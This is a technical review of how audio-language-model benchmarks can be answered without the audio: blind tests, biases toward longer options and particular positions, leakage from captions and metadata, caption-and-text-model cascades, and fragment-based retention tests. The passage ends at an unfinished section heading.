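One question asks which country a guitar accompaniment is "typical" of, with Brazil, Argentina, Venezuela and Cuba as the options. The writer meant the model to recognise the style and know its origin, but Gemini could take "typical" to mean the most widely recognised style, think of bossa nova and answer "Brazil". Another question asks for the name of a "very popular" synthesizer sound. The answer is "supersaw", and the other options, "square", "triangle" and "sine", are basic waveforms rather than popular sounds.

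As with the moo and the cow, using knowledge here is a shortcut only if the model can answer without the recording. Replacing the recording with an Argentine one would test this. A model that recognised the style would change its answer, but one relying on the fame of Brazilian guitar would still answer "Brazil".

Zang and colleagues express this requirement in terms of probability. For a good question, *p*(*c* | *q*, *a*), the probability that a model picks the correct answer *c* given the question *q* and the audio *a*, should be much higher than *p*(*c* | *q*), the probability without the audio. The question may require any amount of knowledge, as long as the recording adds information. In the bansuri example, the probability without audio is already about 96%, so even perfect listening could add only about four percentage points.

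Questions that require more musical expertise don't necessarily depend more on the recording. On the HumMusQA questions that require the least musical training, Gemini scored 64.4% with the recordings and 44.4% without them. On the questions that require the most, it scored 50.5% with the recordings and 50.0% without them. This last group has only about 55 questions, so the estimate is rough, but the recordings seem to have helped Gemini very little on them.

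He and colleagues use the term implicit knowledge retrieval for cases where a model answers correctly without audio but the text contains no explicit clue. They attribute these answers to knowledge acquired in training. This category contains the other 68.9% of the questions that Qwen3-235B judged. One question asks what sounds come at the beginning, and the correct answer is steam hissing followed by speech. The distractors replace the steam with music, footsteps or wind. Nothing in the wording favours steam, but a model might have learned from audio captions that steam and speech often occur together.

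The category may also include clues that Qwen3-235B missed. In another example, the correct answer is "Ducks quacking and liquid splashing". One distractor also mentions ducks and another mentions dripping water, but only the correct answer combines ducks with water. People and language models often write distractors by changing part of the correct answer, so the option that shares the most with the others is a good guess. Qwen3-235B rated all the options as plausible and found no clue. It had also written the questions, so it is a poor independent judge of them.

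The models probably answered some questions in the implicit category correctly by luck rather than knowledge. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least two would be right on about 16% of them, and He and colleagues would count those questions as answerable without audio. They counted 54.8%, far more than luck would explain.

Some models also favour particular answers. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026), the words "nursery rhyme" prompt the answer "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". On yes-or-no questions, models often answer "yes". *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions* (2024) reports this tendency when models are asked whether a recording contains a particular sound, such as that of a dog.

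*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports consistent yes/no biases. One set of 303 questions, created by deleting words, asks whether a recording matches a transcript. Step-Audio-2 scored 2.5% on these questions and Kimi-Audio 13.5%, while random guessing would score 50%. The most likely explanation is that the correct answer is nearly always "no" and the models usually say "yes", although replies in the wrong format could also have lowered the scores. The same bias would raise a model's score on a benchmark where most correct answers are "yes".

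### The length and position of the options

Writers often make the correct answer longer than the others, because it has to be precise enough to be true. López and colleagues found that the longest option was correct in 45.05% of the samples they checked, and that four open LALMs chose it at about that rate or more often. The researchers don't say whether these samples include the options they rephrased, which tend to be longer than the originals.

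| Model | Chose the longest option | When it was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 52.4% | 70.9% | 37% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 50.3% | 77.9% | 28% |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.2% | 76.4% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.5% | 74.3% | 16% |

The last column, calculated from López and colleagues' other figures, is better evidence that models rely on length than the high figures in the third column, which they cite. A model that listened well would also choose the longest option when it was correct. If Audio Flamingo 2 spread its errors evenly over three distractors, the longest would receive a third of them. To choose it 37% of the time, the model would have to be wrong on more than 100% of these questions, which is impossible. It must therefore favour long options, or something that goes with length, such as detail. The same calculation gives error rates of over 80% for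 Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, far above their real ones. For Qwen2.5-Omni it gives about 49%, so its preference for long options is weak at most.

The position of the correct answer can also be a clue. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing the Order*, counted how often each position held the correct answer in 933 four-option questions from MMAU test-mini. The correct answer was A in 38.3% of them, B in 27.5%, C in 21.5% and D in 12.6%. Always answering "A" on these questions would score slightly more than the 37.4% that the eight text backbones averaged on the full test-mini. A 25% baseline is therefore too low for a model that tends to choose A, though this doesn't prove that the backbones used position. MMAR doesn't have this problem, since each position holds between 22.9% and 25.9% of the correct answers.

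Language models that help write benchmarks may be one cause of such imbalances. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models writing multiple-choice questions place the correct answers unevenly, and that most favour A in mathematics. Shuffling the options easily fixes this. López and colleagues found that always choosing the same position scores between 23.2% and 26.2% on the multiple-choice questions of the Spanish benchmark ESCUCHA.

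Models are biased towards certain answer positions, even when the answer key is balanced. Lin and colleagues tested six LALMs with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, then C, then D. Accuracy varied by about 5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Qwen2.5-Omni models, but by nearly 24 for Phi-4-Multimodal, which was often biased towards A and against D. Gemini was generally biased towards D.

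These preferences can also hide a model's ability. When Lin and colleagues gave Phi-4-Multimodal each MMAR question with the answer options in all 24 possible orders and took its most common answer, its accuracy rose from 43.2% to 51.5%. Some of the gain may come from averaging out other inconsistencies.

### Changing the text but not the recording

López and colleagues tested how much these features of the text matter by changing them while keeping the recordings the same. They used MMAU test-mini, MMAR and MMSU, and the four models in the table on length. They tried all 24 orders of the options and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 12B write six new versions each of the questions, the correct answers and the distractors. They changed only one of these elements in each test. They checked 620 rephrasings by hand and found that all kept the original meaning.

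The table shows average accuracy on MMAU as a percentage, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. Each average includes the original version.

| Model | Options reordered | Question rephrased | Correct answer rephrased | Distractors rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 58.9 (57.3–63.0) | 62.3 (61.6–63.0) | 70.1 (63.0–78.2) | 42.7 (27.1–63.0) |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 72.8 (71.4–74.0) | 73.1 (71.7–74.1) | 77.3 (72.7–85.5) | 58.8 (46.4–73.3) |
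| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.1 (65.3–70.6) | 66.5 (65.5–67.6) | 64.9 (59.1–68.5) | 58.9 (52.0–66.0) |
| Kimi-Audio | 63.8 (58.9–71.1) | 68.9 (67.6–71.1) | 77.1 (69.1–86.0) | 54.5 (42.1–71.1) |

Rephrasing the question made little difference, and reordering the options usually changed accuracy by only a few points. Kimi-Audio was the exception, scoring 71.1% with MMAU's original order, the best of the 24 orders, and 58.9% with the worst. A preference for early options would explain this, since the original order puts so many correct answers at A.

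The wording of the options mattered much more. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on MMAU ranged from 46.4% to 73.3% across different versions of the distractors, although the recordings and correct answers were the same. On MMAR, one version reduced Audio Flamingo 2's accuracy to 16.0%, well below chance. Rephrasing the correct answer usually raised accuracy, in Audio Flamingo 2's case from 45.5% to as much as 72.6% on MMAR.

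Length probably explains much of this. The rephrased options averaged 6.1 words, compared with 4.3 in the originals. A model that tends to pick long options is more likely to choose a rephrased one, whether only the correct answer or only the distractors were rephrased. The rephrased options may also have stood out in style. López and colleagues did not test versions of equal length, which would help to separate the effects of length and style.

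Average accuracy doesn't show how often individual answers change, so López and colleagues also report a correctness rate, the share of questions that a model gets right in every version. For Audio Flamingo 3 on MMAU, this rate was 63% across the 24 orders. When they combined reordering with all three kinds of rephrasing, it fell to 45% across seven versions, although average accuracy was still 69.7%. On MMAR, Audio Flamingo 2 averaged 46.1% in the combined test but got only 9% of the questions right every time.

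Since the recording and the meaning stayed the same, these changes in accuracy must come from the form of the text. A difference of a few points between two models on such a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that the higher-scoring model understands audio better.

Sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that a model ignored the recording, or that the text alone would have been enough to find the answer. The model may have used the sound to narrow the choice to two options and then picked the longer one. Lin and colleagues found position bias in text-only models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with no recordings, so position bias alone isn't a sign of poor listening.

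Consistent answers don't prove that a model listened. For HumMusQA, Weck and colleagues asked each question four times with the options in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer all four times on 35.0% of the questions when it had the recordings and on 48.8% when it had only the text, although it was less accurate without the recordings.

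## How do captions and metadata let a model bypass the recording?

Many benchmark questions come from text about a recording. Someone describes the sound, and a language model turns the description into a question without hearing the recording. The question may be easy to guess, or may ask about something nobody could hear, and either is a fault in the benchmark. Researchers also replace the recording with a caption as an experiment. They give the caption to a text-only model, and how well it answers shows how much of the necessary information can be put into words.

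### From a caption to four options

He and colleagues published the prompts they used to generate their 571,118 training questions, a dataset they call AudioMCQ. The process has four steps:

1. They take a recording and its caption from an existing dataset and attach a stock question, such as "Please describe this audio in detail". The caption serves as the answer.
2. Qwen3-235B reads the stock question and the caption. It writes a new question about a detail in the caption, rephrases that detail as the correct answer, and invents three distractors on the same topic.
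3. The same model writes out a chain of reasoning that leads to the answer.
4. The same model grades the result from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including the distractors and the fluency of the language. Any grade below 4 removes the question.

Suppose a model writes a question from the caption "A dog barks while a man talks and a car drives past". It might ask which animal is audible behind the man's voice, and offer a dog, a goat, an owl and a horse. The options are equally short and all fit the question, but a dog is by far the most likely animal to be heard near a man and a passing car. Most clips contain common events like these, so the most likely option is usually correct.

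To prevent this, the prompt requires options of equal length and detail, and a question that "cannot be solved by a language model without audio input". Even so, 54.8% of the questions could be answered without the audio.

The grading step did little to help. It removed only about 0.6% of the questions from the six source datasets, out of seven, that supplied one question per recording, leaving 537,798 of 540,960. The grader had also written the questions, and it could see the answer when it judged each one. Nobody at this stage tested whether a model could answer the questions without the audio, which is the only direct way to find out whether the instruction worked.

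### What the caption leaves behind

MuChoMusic's questions also come from captions, and some are about the caption instead of the recording. Zang and colleagues inspected the benchmark by hand and found two questions whose correct answer is "Not specified in the description". A model that answered with the missing detail after hearing it in the recording would be marked wrong. Eight more questions contain phrases like "based on the description", although the model being tested never receives a description.

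Another 17 questions or answers contain the phrase "recorded in". A listener can't tell from the sound alone where a recording was made, so the caption writer probably got the location from another source, such as a video title. A model can get such a question right only by guessing or recognising the track.

Other answers are too vague for their questions. One question asks who the primary vocalist is, and the answer is "Male". Another asks what makes the opening of a track sound vintage, and the answer is "Effect". The caption writers had no reason to be more precise, and the language model had only their captions to work from.

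These questions passed a check in which paid annotators listened to the recordings. But the annotators saw the same four options as the models, and a person will also pick "Not specified in the description" if the other three clearly don't fit. Agreement among listeners shows that people can find the intended answer, but they may find it by elimination.

To estimate how common such faults are, Zang and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the captions and asked whether each question and answer made sense. It flagged 201 of the 1,187 items, or 16.9%. Some flags were wrong. For example, Claude rejected "Digital bass sound" as inconsistent with a caption that mentions a repeating synthesizer bassline. It could also have missed faults, because it compared the questions with the captions and not with the recordings. If a caption names the town where a song was recorded, a question about the town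 seems sound even if the recording doesn't reveal the answer. The 16.9% is therefore a rough estimate, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

The leftover phrases that Zang and colleagues counted affect at most 27 MuChoMusic questions, about 2% of the benchmark, so they can't explain why the best text-only model scored 56.4%. The larger problem is questions that look normal but have predictable answers.

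*AUDITA* similarly criticises several older datasets for generic questions that models can often answer without audio. One example is "Is someone laughing?", from datasets built on the captions and labels of AudioCaps and AudioSet, two large collections of everyday sounds. Models can probably do this because a writer who starts from a caption tends to ask about the sounds it mentions, so "yes" is a good guess unless someone deliberately adds questions about absent sounds.

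*AUDITA* supports its criticism with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability, each question's difficulty, and each question's discrimination, which is how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. "Is someone laughing?" has low discrimination, but that doesn't by itself prove that people or models answer it without listening, because a question that everybody can answer by ear would too.

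Ambiguity also makes a benchmark worse at separating models that listen well from those that don't. One Clotho-AQA clip contains both a bird and a dog, so the question "What animal is making the sound?" has two correct answers. In other datasets, the answer key accepts only "dog" where a listener might reasonably say "puppy" or "hound". These faults can make a benchmark look harder because they lower the scores of models that heard the recording correctly.

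Automatically generated questions sometimes have answers such as "cannot be determined" or "unclear" because the generator lacked the information. *AUDITA* includes questions from OpenAQA, an automatically generated dataset, and first used a text filter to remove items with such answers. This removed 18.65% of the items, but a text filter can't catch plausible answers that the generator invented.

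### Leakage depends on what the caption records

AudioMCQ allows a comparison of sources because one language model wrote all the questions. The last column shows the share of questions that at least two of three LALMs answered correctly when silence replaced the recording. Random guessing would give about 16%.

| Source | Text supplied to the question writer | Questions | Answered in silence |
|---|---|---|---|
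| CompA-R | Ready-made questions and answers about sounds | 197,218 | 75.5% |
| LP-MusicCaps | Machine-written music captions | 15,560 | 49.2% |
| Clotho | Human captions of everyday sounds | 3,801 | 47.4% |
| MusicCaps | Human music captions | 2,637 | 46.8% |
| SpeechCraft | Machine-written descriptions of speech | 228,033 | 45.6% |
| AudioCaps | Human captions of everyday sounds | 90,549 | 44.9% |
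| TACOS | Human labels of sounds, with times | 33,320 | 26.7% |

Five of the seven sources fall between 44.9% and 49.2%, whether people or machines wrote the captions and whether the subject was speech, music or everyday sound. Human-written captions therefore give little protection against shortcuts. CompA-R raises the share for the whole dataset considerably; without it, the share would be about 44%.

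Unlike the others, CompA-R already consisted of questions and answers. He and colleagues link its high share to its focus on reasoning. Kimi-Audio, the best of the three models when given silence, answered 81.6% of CompA-R's questions correctly, compared with 35.4% for TACOS.

TACOS lists when each sound starts and stops, and the questions ask about order and timing. If the question is when a dog first barks and the options are 2, 8, 14 and 21 seconds, knowing about dogs doesn't help. The prompt for these questions also requires a minimum gap between the times in the options and excludes questions that common knowledge can answer. Since the general prompt included a similar requirement with little success, the kind of fact being asked about is the more likely cause of the difference. The remaining leakage may come from questions about order, because some sequences are more natural than others.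 For example, a car door usually closes before the engine starts.

### Titles, tags and familiar recordings

Metadata can also reach a model through its training. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, trained eight LALMs by self-distillation. In this method, a text-only model reads the labels or description attached to a recording and writes a response. The LALM then learns to produce the same response from the recording instead of the text. If the text contains a fact that isn't audible, such as a place name, the training rewards the LALM for stating it anyway. Lu and colleagues did not measure this risk.

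A model may also have encountered a benchmark's recordings during training. Ma and colleagues collected new audio for MMAR for this reason, and López and colleagues did the same with new Spanish recordings for ESCUCHA. Neither team counts how many test clips appear in any model's training data, so the concern is reasonable, but the size of the problem is unknown. Collecting new audio reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. MMAR's audio comes from public internet videos, which a model's developers could also have collected, so it may not prevent leakage as Ma and colleagues claim.

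A blind test would catch only part of this problem. A model that has memorised the questions and answers can recite them without the recording, which raises its blind score. But a model that has memorised the recordings with their captions needs enough of a clip to recognise it, so it would score at chance without the audio and very well with it, as would a model that understands the audio. To tell these two apart, researchers would need to ask similar questions about old and new recordings. Comparing results on MMAU and MMAR would not be enough, because MMAR has harder questions as well as newer audio.

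The evidence is firmer for a milder form of familiarity, where a model trains on one part of a dataset and is tested on another. This teaches the model which sounds are common in the dataset and how people describe them, though it isn't memorisation. *TAC* (Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that writes captions with start and end times, and compares it with captioning models including Audio Flamingo 3 on AudioCaps and Clotho. Unlike TAC, the competing models had trained on these datasets. AudioMCQ uses the training portions of both datasets, so its silence scores may partly reflect memory of the captions themselves.

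### Answering from a caption instead of the recording

Sakshi and colleagues tested cascades on MMAU in 2024 with weak and strong captions. The weak captions came from a separate tool for each kind of audio, including the small "base" version of Whisper for speech. The strong captions were detailed descriptions from the LALM Qwen2-Audio-Instruct.

On the main test set of 9,000 questions, GPT-4o scored 48.7% with the weak captions and 58.7% with the strong ones. The best LALM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 53.0% with the recordings. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, which generated the strong captions, scored 52.5% when it answered the questions itself. GPT-4o scored about six points higher with those captions, so Qwen2-Audio-Instruct must have detected more in the recordings than it used in its own answers.

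Better captions raised GPT-4o's score by 20 points on everyday sounds and 10 on music, but by less than half a point on speech. It already scored 68.3% on speech from Whisper transcripts alone, compared with 55.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the recordings. Most of MMAU's speech questions seem to depend mainly on the words spoken.

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMAR with two captioners and two text-only models.

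| Model that answers | Captions by Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | Captions by Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| OpenAI o1 | 53.0% | 54.4% |

Replacing the captioner added a little over one point, and replacing the reader added about two and a half. With captions by Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did better still, at 55.5%. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct itself scored about 30% on MMAR, no better than guessing. DeepSeek-R1's higher score suggests that Qwen2-Audio-Instruct's captions contained useful information from the recordings, although part of that score must come from guessing and from clues in the text.

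Qwen2.5-Omni scored 56.7% with the recordings, more than either model got from its captions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 65.6%. Ma and colleagues interpreted this as favouring models that process audio and text together, but later cascades scored higher than both models.

### Better captions and a ceiling near 70%

Lu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe the recordings in MMAU test-mini and MMAR, including the speech, the speaking style and the order of events. They then gave these captions to 17 text-only or text-fed models. They also varied the captions while keeping Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model that read them. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy as a percentage.

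| Questions | Whisper transcript only | Omni-Captioner caption | Gemini 2.5 Pro caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, all | 61.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| MMAU, everyday sounds | 52.6 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| MMAU, music | 53.6 | 61.1 | 66.5 |
| MMAU, speech | 79.0 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| MMAR, all | 61.6 | 65.5 | 71.8 |
| MMAR, everyday sounds | 41.2 | 51.5 | 64.9 |
| MMAR, music | 44.7 | 46.1 | 49.0 |
| MMAR, speech | 77.6 | 77.2 | 82.0 |

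On MMAU's speech questions, the transcript did as well as a full description of the voice and setting. On MMAR, the description added about four points. On everyday sounds, the transcript did worse than the description, as expected, since Whisper transcribes words and not barking or breaking glass. The transcript's score of 52.6% on MMAU's everyday sounds is close to a blind score.

With the Gemini captions, the strongest models had similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 70.8% and 71.9% on MMAU and between 69.8% and 71.8% on MMAR. Weaker models scored lower with the same captions. Qwen3-8B scored 66.8% on MMAU and 62.0% on MMAR, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.6% and 51.6%.

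The captions can't fully explain the ceiling, although Lu and colleagues blame them, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did hardly better with the recordings, scoring 71.6% on MMAU and 74.7% on MMAR. The MMAU difference was seven questions in a thousand. If the captions had left out much that Gemini could detect, the recordings should have helped it more. The limit probably comes from how much Gemini detects in the audio, along with some questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. Human listeners scored 82% on the original version of test-mini, so better listening could still raise scores somewhat.

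Lu and colleagues also compared cascades with open LALMs. On MMAR, Qwen3-8B scored 62.0% with Gemini's captions, ahead of Audio Flamingo 3 (58.6%) and Qwen2.5-Omni (56.7%) with the recordings. They suggest that the audio encoders of such models lose fine detail, but the comparison can't establish this because the captions came from a much stronger commercial model. Their own LALM, built on Qwen3-8B with Whisper's encoder, allows a closer comparison. It scored 53.0% with the recordings, nine points below Qwen3-8B with Gemini's captions, but Gemini also had far more training than this small LALM.

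Timestamps make captions more useful for questions about order and duration. Kumar and colleagues built TAC from Qwen2-Audio, the same small model that had scored at chance on MMAR. They trained it on about 150,000 artificial mixtures in which they knew exactly when each sound began and ended. In a typical line of output, TAC describes a dog barking aggressively from 0.5 to 2.3 seconds. For speech, TAC marks who talks when, and Whisper transcribes the words.

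| Benchmark | TAC captions read by Qwen3-Next-80B | TAC captions read by Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 73.9% | 72.2% |
| MMAR | 60.1% | 71.9% |
| MMSU | 65.0% | 72.4% |
| MMAU-Pro | 62.5% | 62.9% |

On MMAR and MMSU, the stronger reader gained 12 and 7 points from the same captions. On MMAU-Pro it gained almost nothing, which suggests that the captions lack the information needed to answer the remaining questions. Kumar and colleagues report this kind of saturation when a caption omits the evidence.

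The clearest gap is in music. On MMAU's music questions, the two readers scored 62.6% and 63.4%, about ten points below Audio-Thinker, an LALM that had the recordings. On everyday sounds, they scored slightly higher than Audio-Thinker. TAC's descriptions of music aren't detailed enough to name a chord progression, for example. TAC also reports dramatic events such as gunshots too often, possibly because it was trained on artificial mixtures.

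Caption quality matters even when a very strong model reads the captions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.1% on MMAR with captions from Qwen3-Omni-Captioner, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.9% with captions from TAC.

### Transcripts of long and difficult speech

López and colleagues transcribed the ESCUCHA recordings with Whisper and gave the text to Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters. It scored higher than nearly every model that could process audio.

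| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, with the recording | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with a Whisper transcript | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the recording | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with the recording | 50.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, with the recording | 49.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B, with the recording | 49.3% |
| Voxtral-Mini, with the recording | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, with no transcript | 41.0% |

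The transcript probably helped in two ways, by containing the answers and by sparing the text model a hard listening task. About half of the benchmark's questions require recognising what someone said, and a hundred of its items are spoken instructions, which a transcript reproduces in full. The recordings are also difficult to process. A quarter of the questions come with more than ten minutes of audio, and up to 85, and a small model can process an hour of text more easily than an hour of sound. The recordings come from YouTube and contain background noise and music, and Whisper copes well with noise.

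A trained human annotator scored 90.1%, 30 points above the cascade. The gap may come partly from questions about tone, accent or sound quality that no transcript could answer, and partly from errors by Whisper and the small text model.

Transcripts are much less useful on *AUDITA*, whose trivia questions are mostly about music, films and famous voices. Models averaged 4.26% on free-form answers when given a transcript and 8.86% when given the recordings. Sometimes the words are enough, as when a model identified Joni Mitchell as the songwriter of "River" from a transcript of the lyrics but not from the recording alone. For a choral piece by Carl Orff, the transcript contained nothing useful, and the model needed the sound.

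The same comparison is harder to interpret when models are given answer options. Models scored 7.05% with a transcript and 15.65% with the recording, both well below chance. *AUDITA* attributes the low scores to attractive distractors. However, models given only the question and options scored 1.29%. Distractors could cause a score that low only if the correct answer nearly always looked like the worst option. Refusals and replies that named no option are a more likely cause.

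### What a good cascade score proves

A blind test removes all information from the recording. A caption restores some of it, because the captioner listened to the recording. When a text-only model scores 70% from captions, the score shows that the information needed for those answers can be put into words, and that the reasoning can be done after the listening. It doesn't show that 70% of the benchmark can be solved without audio.

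In TAC, the captioner writes without knowing the question, so if its general description still contains the answer, that suggests the question is about something prominent in the recording. If the captioner saw the question first, it could write the answer into the caption, and the experiment would show much less. A test of fine listening should ask about details that a general description would leave out, such as which of two similar notes is higher.

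Measuring how much a caption contributes requires the same text model's blind score. ESCUCHA reports this baseline, and its transcripts raised Qwen3-4B's score by 19 points. Captions can be assessed roughly by comparing studies. Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.4% on MMAR with Gemini's captions and 32.2% in the text-only tests by López, Kesiraju and Luque, so nearly all of its success beyond guessing came from the captions. The main comparisons for GPT-4o on MMAU and for Gemini 3 Pro with TAC lack a blind baseline, which matters because models that are good at using captions are also good at guessing without them.

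A low cascade score may mean that words can't express what the question asks about, or that the captioner missed it, left it out or got it wrong. On the same MMAR questions, cascade scores rose from about 51% to 72% within a year because the captions and the models reading them improved.

If a cascade does well on a benchmark, that benchmark can't show whether a model can reason about sound itself rather than a description of it. A cascade is still a good system for someone who only wants answers about recordings.

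### When is a transcript enough?

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a formal test for speech. Let *A* be the spoken recording, *T* its transcript and *Y* the correct answer. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *Y*) measures how much knowing the recording reduces uncertainty about the answer, and *I*(*T*; *Y*) does the same for the transcript. Billa calls the difference the acoustic surplus:

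Δ*I* = *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*T*; *Y*)

The surplus can't be negative, because the speech recogniser makes the transcript from the recording and can't add information about the answer. When the surplus is close to zero, as in identifying the topic of a news item, the task is text-sufficient. When tone of voice matters, as with emotion or sarcasm, the surplus should be larger, and Billa calls the task text-insufficient.

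The hypothesis is that on text-sufficient tasks, an LALM and a cascade with the same text backbone will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because two systems can use the same information differently, so the hypothesis needs an experiment.

Billa tested four LALMs and paired three of them with cascades that use the same backbone. Similar accuracy doesn't show that two systems work alike, since they may fail on different questions. Billa therefore measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

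Ultravox, an LALM built on Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with its matched cascade at a κ of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on whether a film review is positive. When both systems got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so the mistake arose in the language model rather than in speech recognition.

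Sharing a backbone affected how closely the systems agreed. On the common-sense questions, agreement between Ultravox and a cascade built on a different backbone, Qwen2.5-7B, was only 0.65. Someone comparing those two systems might have attributed differences caused by the language model to the audio encoder.

Not every LALM behaves this way. Qwen2-Audio's agreement with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on the same tasks. The text-sufficient tasks also use synthetic voices reading written text, so tone of voice adds little information. They test how models behave when the words are enough, but they don't measure how often that is the case in real conversation.

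Billa also examined the intermediate states of Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox with the logit lens, a technique that converts those states into the words they most resemble. Words from the transcript emerged as the models processed the speech, and erasing the text-related part of the states worsened the models' performance. An LALM with access to the recording may therefore work much like a cascade, but with the transcript formed internally.

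### Words against tone of voice

Models that hear the voice should have an advantage in recognizing emotion and sarcasm. Billa tested emotion with 2,610 lines from the sitcom *Friends*, each labelled with one of seven emotions, and sarcasm with 690 clips from television shows. Both sets contain real actors' voices.

| System | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper transcript read by Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 60.0% |
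| Ultravox | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.2% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9% | 68.1% |

On emotion, all the open LALMs did worse than the cascades. Billa concludes that the same is true of sarcasm, but Phi-4-Multimodal was one point ahead there. That difference is seven clips and could easily be luck. Gemini's eight-point lead on sarcasm is the only clear advantage for a model given the recording. On emotion, Gemini did no better than a 7-billion-parameter model given a transcript.

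The cascade in the table has a different backbone from the open LALMs, so part of its lead may come from better text comprehension. Still, the open models show little sign of benefiting from the voice. Qwen2-Audio was right on only 52.8% of two-way sarcasm questions. It agreed with its matched cascade hardly more than chance predicts (κ of about 0.05), possibly because it used something in the audio that the transcript lacks, but whatever it did differently didn't help.

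These tasks also don't completely separate words from voice. Scriptwriters put emotion into the lines as well as leaving it to the actors. A text model can often recognise a sarcastic line from its exaggerated praise, which is how it can score 60% on sarcasm from the transcript alone. Even Gemini's higher score could include clips where the words and tone indicated the same answer.

A stricter test makes the words and the tone of voice conflict. An actor says "What wonderful news" in a despairing voice, and the model has to name the emotion in the voice. A model that relies on the words will answer "joy" instead of "sadness". Recording the same sentence in several emotions also works, because every version has the same transcript. Billa cites an earlier study, LISTEN, which found that speech models rely on the transcript even when they have to recognise emotion.

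Captions complicate such a test because, unlike transcripts, they can describe how someone sounds. If a captioner writes that a man sounds close to tears, a text-only model can answer correctly without hearing him. The cascade as a whole has still used his tone of voice, since the captioner detected it. Some features of speech are harder to pass on in writing. When Lu and colleagues asked 12 open text-only models general four-option questions about sound, the models averaged 48.7% on rhyme and 49.1% on syllables and stress. Their knowledge of how words sound comes from spelling and from what people write about pronunciation, so they may be unable to tell which words rhyme even from an accurate transcript.

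## How much of the recording does a model need to hear?

Blind tests remove the whole recording, and cascades replace it with text. Foo and colleagues also tried giving the model only part of the recording. If the model answers a question as well with half the recording as with all of it, the question probably doesn't test whether the model can follow the recording from beginning to end.

### The fragment test

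Foo and colleagues cut each recording into *N* equal fragments, with *N* running from 2 to 5, and put the same question to the model once for each. The retention rate is the average accuracy on single fragments divided by the accuracy with the whole recording:

*R*(*N*) = [ (1/|*Q*|) Σ*q* (1/*N*) Σ*k* *c*(*q*, *k*) ] / Acc

Here |*Q*| is the number of questions, *c*(*q*, *k*) is 1 if the model answers question *q* correctly from fragment *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and Acc is the accuracy with the whole recording.

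Suppose a test has four questions and the model answers three correctly (75%) when given the whole recordings. When given only one half of a recording at a time, it answers one question correctly with either half, another with the first half only, and the other two with neither. Its average accuracy on halves is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4, or 37.5%, and the retention rate is 37.5/75, or 50%.

The table gives the results for half-recordings, averaged over the same eight LALMs as in the blind test. The last column, calculated from the other scores, shows how much of the improvement over the blind score remains when the model has only half.

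| Questions | Whole recording | Half | No audio | Retention rate | Audio gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, MMAU | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.5% | 86% | 65% |
| Speech, MMAR | 61.9% | 52.7% | 34.9% | 85% | 66% |
| Speech, MMAU-Pro | 57.6% | 49.6% | 33.0% | 86% | 67% |
| Everyday sounds, MMAU | 72.8% | 68.3% | 47.2% | 94% | 82% |
| Music, MMAU | 65.9% | 64.6% | 47.1% | 98% | 93% |
| Everyday sounds, MMAU-Pro | 44.5% | 43.7% | 41.6% | 98% | 72% |

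The retention rate looks high partly because it counts answers that need no audio. On MMAU's speech questions, a model given no recording would still retain 59% of its score. The last column removes this effect, but its figure for everyday sounds on MMAU-Pro means little because the whole recording adds only about three points there.

To interpret that column, suppose the evidence for an answer is always in one half of the recording. The model would do as well with that half as with the whole recording, and as badly with the other half as with no recording, so it would keep 50% of the gain. If either half were enough, it would keep 100%. Music comes close to 100%, as expected for questions about genre or instruments, since a guitar usually plays in both halves of a ten-second clip. Speech keeps about 65%, so many answers must depend on words in one particular half. Some may need both halves,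 but an average can't distinguish these cases.

Retention fell gradually as the number of fragments rose to five. The largest drop with halves, from 52.6% to 36.2%, was on 87 MMAU-Pro items that test whether a model follows spoken instructions, which are often useless when cut in half.

### How many questions need more than one fragment?

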